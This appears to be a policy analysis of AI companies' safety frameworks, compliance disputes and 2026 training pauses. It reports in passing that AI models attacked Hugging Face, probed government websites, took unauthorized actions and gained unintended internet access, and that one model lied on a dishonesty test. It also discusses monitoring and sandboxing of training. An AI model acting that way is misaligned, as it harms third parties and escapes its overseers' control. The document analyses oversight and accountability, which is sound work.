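METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two others are borderline. IBM has summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Four of the six companies with no framework were among the sixteen original signatories, as were IBM and Samsung. So four of the original signatories clearly broke the promise, or six if the IBM and Samsung documents don't count.

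The count also includes at least one company that was late. In February 2025, xAI published a draft made up mostly of placeholders, and it didn't publish a fuller version until August, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies and has accused several companies of breaking them.

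In the August version, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous if it can act by itself, as coding agents do. Numerical limits like this one are rare in safety frameworks. They make a breach easier to spot, but a company can still argue about which models they cover.

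### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

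Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table sets these grades beside the other two measures.

| Company | White House pledges, score at the end of 2024 | Safety framework by December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
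| Amazon | 67% | Yes | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not sign | No | D− |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | No, but did not sign at Seoul | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes, but late | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No, but did not sign at Seoul | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

The index measures how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek could fail without breaking any promises, because it had promised so little. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all lost credit for weakening or dropping pledges to pause, although changing a pledge is not the same as breaking it. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

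Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, which lets customers add their own safety controls.

The graders' views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than the ranking. Wang and colleagues used a different method and ranked the same three of these companies highest. But both measures reward disclosure. None of the three companies that failed answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, so their grades partly reflect their lack of response. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

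Scores like these also combine many small judgments, which can hide how hard it is to decide whether a company has kept a particular promise. Three disputed cases show this difficulty.

### Google and the updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons at length about hard problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In version 3.0 of its framework, which took effect the previous September, Google DeepMind had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

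Gallagher argues that the update qualified because Gemini 3 Pro had scored only 31.1%. The previous Deep Think, which had scored 45.1%, is a fairer comparison, but a rise from 45% to 85% still looks material.

Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. It then said it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, the company released a newer model along with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, which would mean Google had defended the release with tests of the older one.

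Google has a reasonable defense. It had promised to test, which didn't require publishing the results on the day of release, and a high score on abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model is dangerous. If it ran the additional evaluations before the launch, it probably kept its word. But it didn't mention them in its first answer, and outsiders could not check when it ran them or what it found.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

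In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune (2024) reported that the team's computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker report put the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

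OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it had pledged the computing power to AI safety, not to that team. By this account, safety work elsewhere in the company also counts, but OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to calculate the total. The schedule was also unclear. Quartz reported one person's complaint that OpenAI never settled whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years".

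Even 5% a year is more than twice the share that the New Yorker reported, if both percentages are of the same total. But the four-year pledge isn't due until mid-2027, and it covers only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company now has 20 times as much, it could still meet the entire pledge with 1% of its current total.

If the anonymous accounts are right, OpenAI broke the promise as its own safety researchers understood it. It may still keep the promise it later described to the senators, though that promise would be worth much less. A clearer pledge would have specified who would get the computing power, what share they would get each year, and what total that share was based on.

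### OpenAI and California's safety law

Since January 2026, a company that breaks its own safety framework can also be breaking California's SB 53. The first public accusation came within weeks, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. It was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required such a model to have safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and similar behavior, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

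OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, although the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI had introduced other protections against misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

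OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it was perfectly clear. Even if the wording is ambiguous, OpenAI wrote it and could have clarified it before the release. Courts commonly read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and readers of a safety framework have good reason to do the same. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

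In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI promised to assign every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of the California law in 2026.

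OpenAI says it is "confident" that it has complied, and points to its Preparedness Framework, under which it assessed these models. This is a fair answer for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both documents cover, but a poor one for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but unless it publishes them, its defense is weaker here than in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

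### Judging one's own thresholds

People also disagree about whether a company's own condition for acting has been met. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have already reached Critical for cybersecurity, the level that triggers OpenAI's promise to halt development. OpenAI did not confirm until September that any model had reached Critical. But it had halted development in July, so it may have done much of what the promise required without accepting that the promise applied.

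Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described why such judgments are hard to trust. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. If a company did, scores based on published documents would be unlikely to show it.

### Promises that change before they are tested

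Rewriting promises, as Anthropic did with its old commitment to pause, also distorts any measure of compliance. Suppose a company makes ten promises, deletes four that it would have broken, and keeps the other six. It then has a perfect record under its current policy, even though it kept only six of its original ten promises.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measures how common such changes are. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one, traced 710 commitments from one version to the next, and recorded any change in what a commitment covered or required. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less binding place. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

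Zhu then checked whether readers could learn about the changes from the companies' own summaries. For 64% of the material changes, including additions, the summaries did not identify what had changed and in which direction. The figure drops to 30% if a vague mention of the general subject counts. The summaries failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. For example, OpenAI once promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this.

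These figures need some caution. Claude models did much of the initial coding and all the reliability checks, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu also counts a minor loosening and the loss of a pause commitment as one change each. Some of the weakened commitments may have been useless, as Amodei says many fixed requirements are. Still, an outsider who compares a company's conduct only with its latest framework will miss most of what Zhu found. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

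A company can also choose which of its promises the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers that carry no binding safeguards. If that is right, Anthropic could depart from the Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily violating the law's requirement that a company follow its own framework.

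### Deadlines for the White House accord

On 3 December, the White House published deadlines that the six signatories of the September 2026 accord had agreed to, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

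The promise to hire an auditor will be one of the easiest so far to check, because on 1 January a company will either have hired one or not. The promise about the board committee is weaker, since a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has arguably kept it. Stan also notes that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could therefore comply by hiring one just before the deadline and giving it nothing to examine until 2028.

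## Whether development slowed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their training. Whether their promises constrained them depends on what they would have done without the promises. Suppose a company stops training for 14 days after an accident. If worried customers and engineers would have made it stop for 10 days anyway, its promise accounts for only the other four days.

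A company can also change what it does without affecting when dangerous AI arrives. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. By that definition, a company that delays one training run while its researchers continue all their other work may hardly have slowed down.

### Other causes of a delay

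Nobody can rerun 2026 without the promises, but other causes of a delay tend to leave different traces:

- Incident: The delay begins soon after something goes wrong and ends once the company has repaired it.
- Government pressure: The delay follows threats of regulation, and the company makes sure that officials hear about it.
- Scarce computing power: The company needs its chips for something else, such as serving customers.
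- Commercial timing: The delay falls between two products, or at a moment when rivals are slower too.
- Disappointing results: A training run has gone badly, and safety is a more flattering explanation.

A promise would be easiest to believe if the company stopped development at a threshold it had published, without being prompted by an accident or public outcry, while its rivals continued.

### Delays before 2026

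Companies were delaying models for safety reasons before they had safety frameworks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It released the largest version that November. In its announcement, OpenAI quoted a line from its Charter predicting that safety concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The Charter seems to have influenced the decision, although the line is only a forecast and did not require OpenAI to withhold anything.

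Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Waiting probably cost Anthropic a great deal, and no written policy required it, since the company didn't publish its Responsible Scaling Policy until that September. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's release of a model whose weights anyone could download, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released it within a month.

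In these cases, the companies held back finished models but continued to build new ones. The 2026 cases are different because the companies also stopped or postponed training.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause came in July, right after its models attacked Hugging Face. In a brief report, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) said the company immediately suspended the use of frontier models on its research clusters for tasks in which they might run code. On 8 August, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some internal work on Astra and delayed the model's wider release.

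On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account. It said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and that some of that work had already resumed. The largest planned run would stay on hold until OpenAI had validated its safety measures. Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring, which is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

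This overhead could slow OpenAI more than the pause did. If half of the computing power OpenAI devotes to research goes to running models that it has to monitor, monitoring adds 10% to the total computing power needed. A fixed supply of chips then does about 9% less research, a loss of almost five weeks' work over a year.

OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, a level at which its Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development. Altman also linked the pause to earlier statements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we always said we would take action" in such a situation. Of all the stops in 2026, this one most plausibly resulted from a written commitment.

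The claim is still not very strong. The evidence about Astra was preliminary, so the promise had not clearly taken effect, and smaller training runs continued. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. An attack on another company would also have given any developer reason to check its systems. At most, the promise may have made the August pause longer or broader than the attack alone would have.

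Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from employees of frontier developers. The letter appeared in the last days of July, too late to explain the first stop, since OpenAI had publicly admitted the attack by 22 July. It could have influenced the August decision, though it did not ask companies to stop. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the letter but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

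Yicai also quotes skeptics who suspected that the pause was marketing or a cover for disappointing training runs. Outsiders can't rule out either. But the pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI, whose investors were reportedly unhappy that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. Altman limited the commercial damage by saying that new models were still due soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September.

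The second pause began on about 25 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a more immediate cause: a research model had gained limited internet access in September because of a configuration error. Lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down.

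OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident of its safeguards. It made this conditional commitment after stopping, so the commitment can't have caused the stop and could only have affected how long the stop lasted.

The pause lasted about four weeks. On 23 October, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then it had cut off frontier training from the internet. It had also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This is a more substantial change than a promise to be careful, although OpenAI itself decided when it was confident enough to resume.

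### Anthropic's pauses and its November delay

In mid-August, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. By 1 September, it had disclosed slowing some of its work after its models took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and work on new features stopped. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria to finish its new work.

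In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, whereas OpenAI still had a promise to halt at Critical. Both companies had incidents and both paused some training, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the written promises. OpenAI appears to have stopped more of its work, but with only two companies and different incidents, one can't conclude much from that difference.

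Anthropic's actions in November are harder to attribute to an incident. Amodei wrote that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed their pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company also paused general releases of new advanced models and adopted its 14-day wait. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety work from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models).

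The table compares these actions with OpenAI's.

| Action in 2026 | Did an earlier written commitment require it? | Did an incident prompt it? | What did leaders choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: suspended some uses of frontier models in research | Not clearly | Yes | How much to suspend |
| OpenAI, August: two-week stop to some reinforcement learning, largest run on hold | Possibly, if Astra was Critical | Yes, in part | How much to stop, and for how long |
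| OpenAI, September: four-week stop to training of its latest models | OpenAI cited no threshold | Yes | When the safeguards were good enough |
| Anthropic, summer: paused some training environments and moved 150 engineers | No known requirement | Yes | How much to pause |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining delay | No | No, according to Amodei | Whether to delay at all |
| Anthropic, November: 14-day wait | No | None reported | Whether to wait, and which models count |
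| Anthropic, November: pause in general releases | No known requirement | None reported | Whether to pause, and when to end it |
| Anthropic, November: moved over 100 technical staff | No | None reported | Whom to move, and for how long |

Anthropic's former policy might have required a halt when the company reported reaching its automated-research threshold in November. Anthropic could therefore say it voluntarily did some of what that policy would have required, but delaying one stage of training by six weeks is much less than halting until adequate safeguards exist.

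A public position can still influence a company when no written clause binds it. In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, so starting an even larger training run on schedule would have looked hypocritical. He presents the November measures as first steps towards following his own proposals for legislation, and hopes to "formalize" them over time. If he does, a written commitment could cause a future delay.

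He makes another promise in parentheses in the same essay. He writes that Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on the company's own belief, so outsiders could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken it.

Commercial timing might explain some of the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic had completed its $81 billion share sale only days earlier, so it could afford a delay more easily than most companies. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on later training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing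 ahead. The METR employees working inside Anthropic could also check what the company had originally scheduled and what it used its chips for during the delay.

A third commenter observed that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's two-week and four-week stops do add up to six weeks, though they covered different work. If Anthropic's leaders expected OpenAI to run late, they may have given up little of their lead by delaying. That would make the delay a less impressive sacrifice, but it would also show how one company's pause can make another's easier.

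### What a six-week delay changes

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, stopping all work for six weeks would lose it almost half its lead. If it were two months ahead, it would lose about 70%.

The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland reports that its model gives a median effect of 2–3 days on the arrival of dangerous capabilities, although the group thinks this is slightly too low.

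The two figures measure different things. Amodei compares a delay in one training run with the gap between companies, while the AI Futures Project estimates when AI will become dangerous. Anthropic is postponing pretraining but not research. During those six weeks, its staff and existing models can still look for better training methods, test them in small runs and improve finished models with reinforcement learning. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they learn.

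A simplified example gives a similar estimate. Suppose the next Claude model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster than its current models do. Getting the new model six weeks late then sets the company back by 6% of 42 days' research, or about two and a half days. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the same delay would set the company back by three weeks. The estimate is small because each new model is only a modest improvement on the one before.

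The example also shows where the estimate could be wrong. If the postponed model would be the first with some dangerous ability, people would face that danger up to six weeks later, because research done with older models wouldn't produce the ability sooner. Such a case can be missed in an average over many possible futures.

The AI Futures Project expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, because Anthropic would repeat it for every new model that advances the frontier. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) provides a more drastic measure, also included in the table, which limits how much of its computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. The figures are only roughly comparable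 because the milestones differ.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
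| At most 15% of computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The period when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

A wait delays superintelligence less than one might expect because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The cap works better because it reduces the research itself. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company initially spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that work by more than three-quarters. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised anything like this.

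OpenAI's September pause may have slowed development more than Anthropic's delay did, since it stopped the internal use of the company's most advanced models. If AI was making OpenAI's research 1.7 times as fast (the AI Futures Project's figure for Anthropic), four weeks without any help from AI would have produced only about 16 days' worth of research at the company's usual pace. OpenAI would have lost almost 12 days, plus whatever the missing training would have added. But only the most advanced models were out of use, so the real loss of help was probably much smaller.

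There are two reasons not to rely heavily on the figure of 2–3 days. The AI Futures Project's own model had recently underestimated how fast AI research would accelerate. The figure also covers only the pretraining delay. If moving more than 100 people to safety work slowed capabilities research by 5% for six months, that would add about nine days.

Supporters of the delay can also argue that its value shouldn't be measured in days, because Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. If better security prevents a rival from stealing the weights, it could preserve months of lead that Anthropic would otherwise lose. Critics of Anthropic are more interested in how little it has given up. Mowshowitz writes that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions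 in ways that are not obvious.

### Signs that development was still speeding up

Both companies kept spending heavily. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to Yicai. Its operating costs were therefore about $19 billion, up from $15 billion in the first quarter. Those quarters ended before the pauses, and not all of the money goes into building models. But Yicai also reports that in early August, after the first incidents, Anthropic agreed to buy $10 billion of computing power from a cloud startup, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected a long halt.

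Higher spending doesn't rule out the possibility that a company's promises slowed its development. A company whose costs rose by a quarter might still have moved faster without those promises. It could also use new computing power to serve customers or do safety research. Still, a company that keeps buying more chips has a stronger financial reason to keep its next pause short.

AI's share of the research was growing too. In October, when training of OpenAI's latest models was on hold for most of the month, OpenAI's agents finished twice the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that they had in March. The pause therefore can't have removed AI from OpenAI's research, although the agents might have finished a larger share in October without the pause.

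METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to this acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered far too fast. Anthropic was moving at this pace even after it had paused some training environments and moved 150 engineers to other work. Its November measures were too recent to affect the estimate.

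The intervals between major models are a weaker sign, because companies choose the model names and OpenAI also released several intermediate models. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but only 13 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, even though it paused some work on Astra the month before its launch.

If Altman was right that the August pause would affect later releases, its effect should appear only in the models after Astra. OpenAI doesn't publish a schedule for those models, so outsiders can't tell whether any are late. A company that wanted to show it had slowed down could give its auditor a dated training plan before each pause and let the auditor publish afterwards how the actual training differed from the plan.
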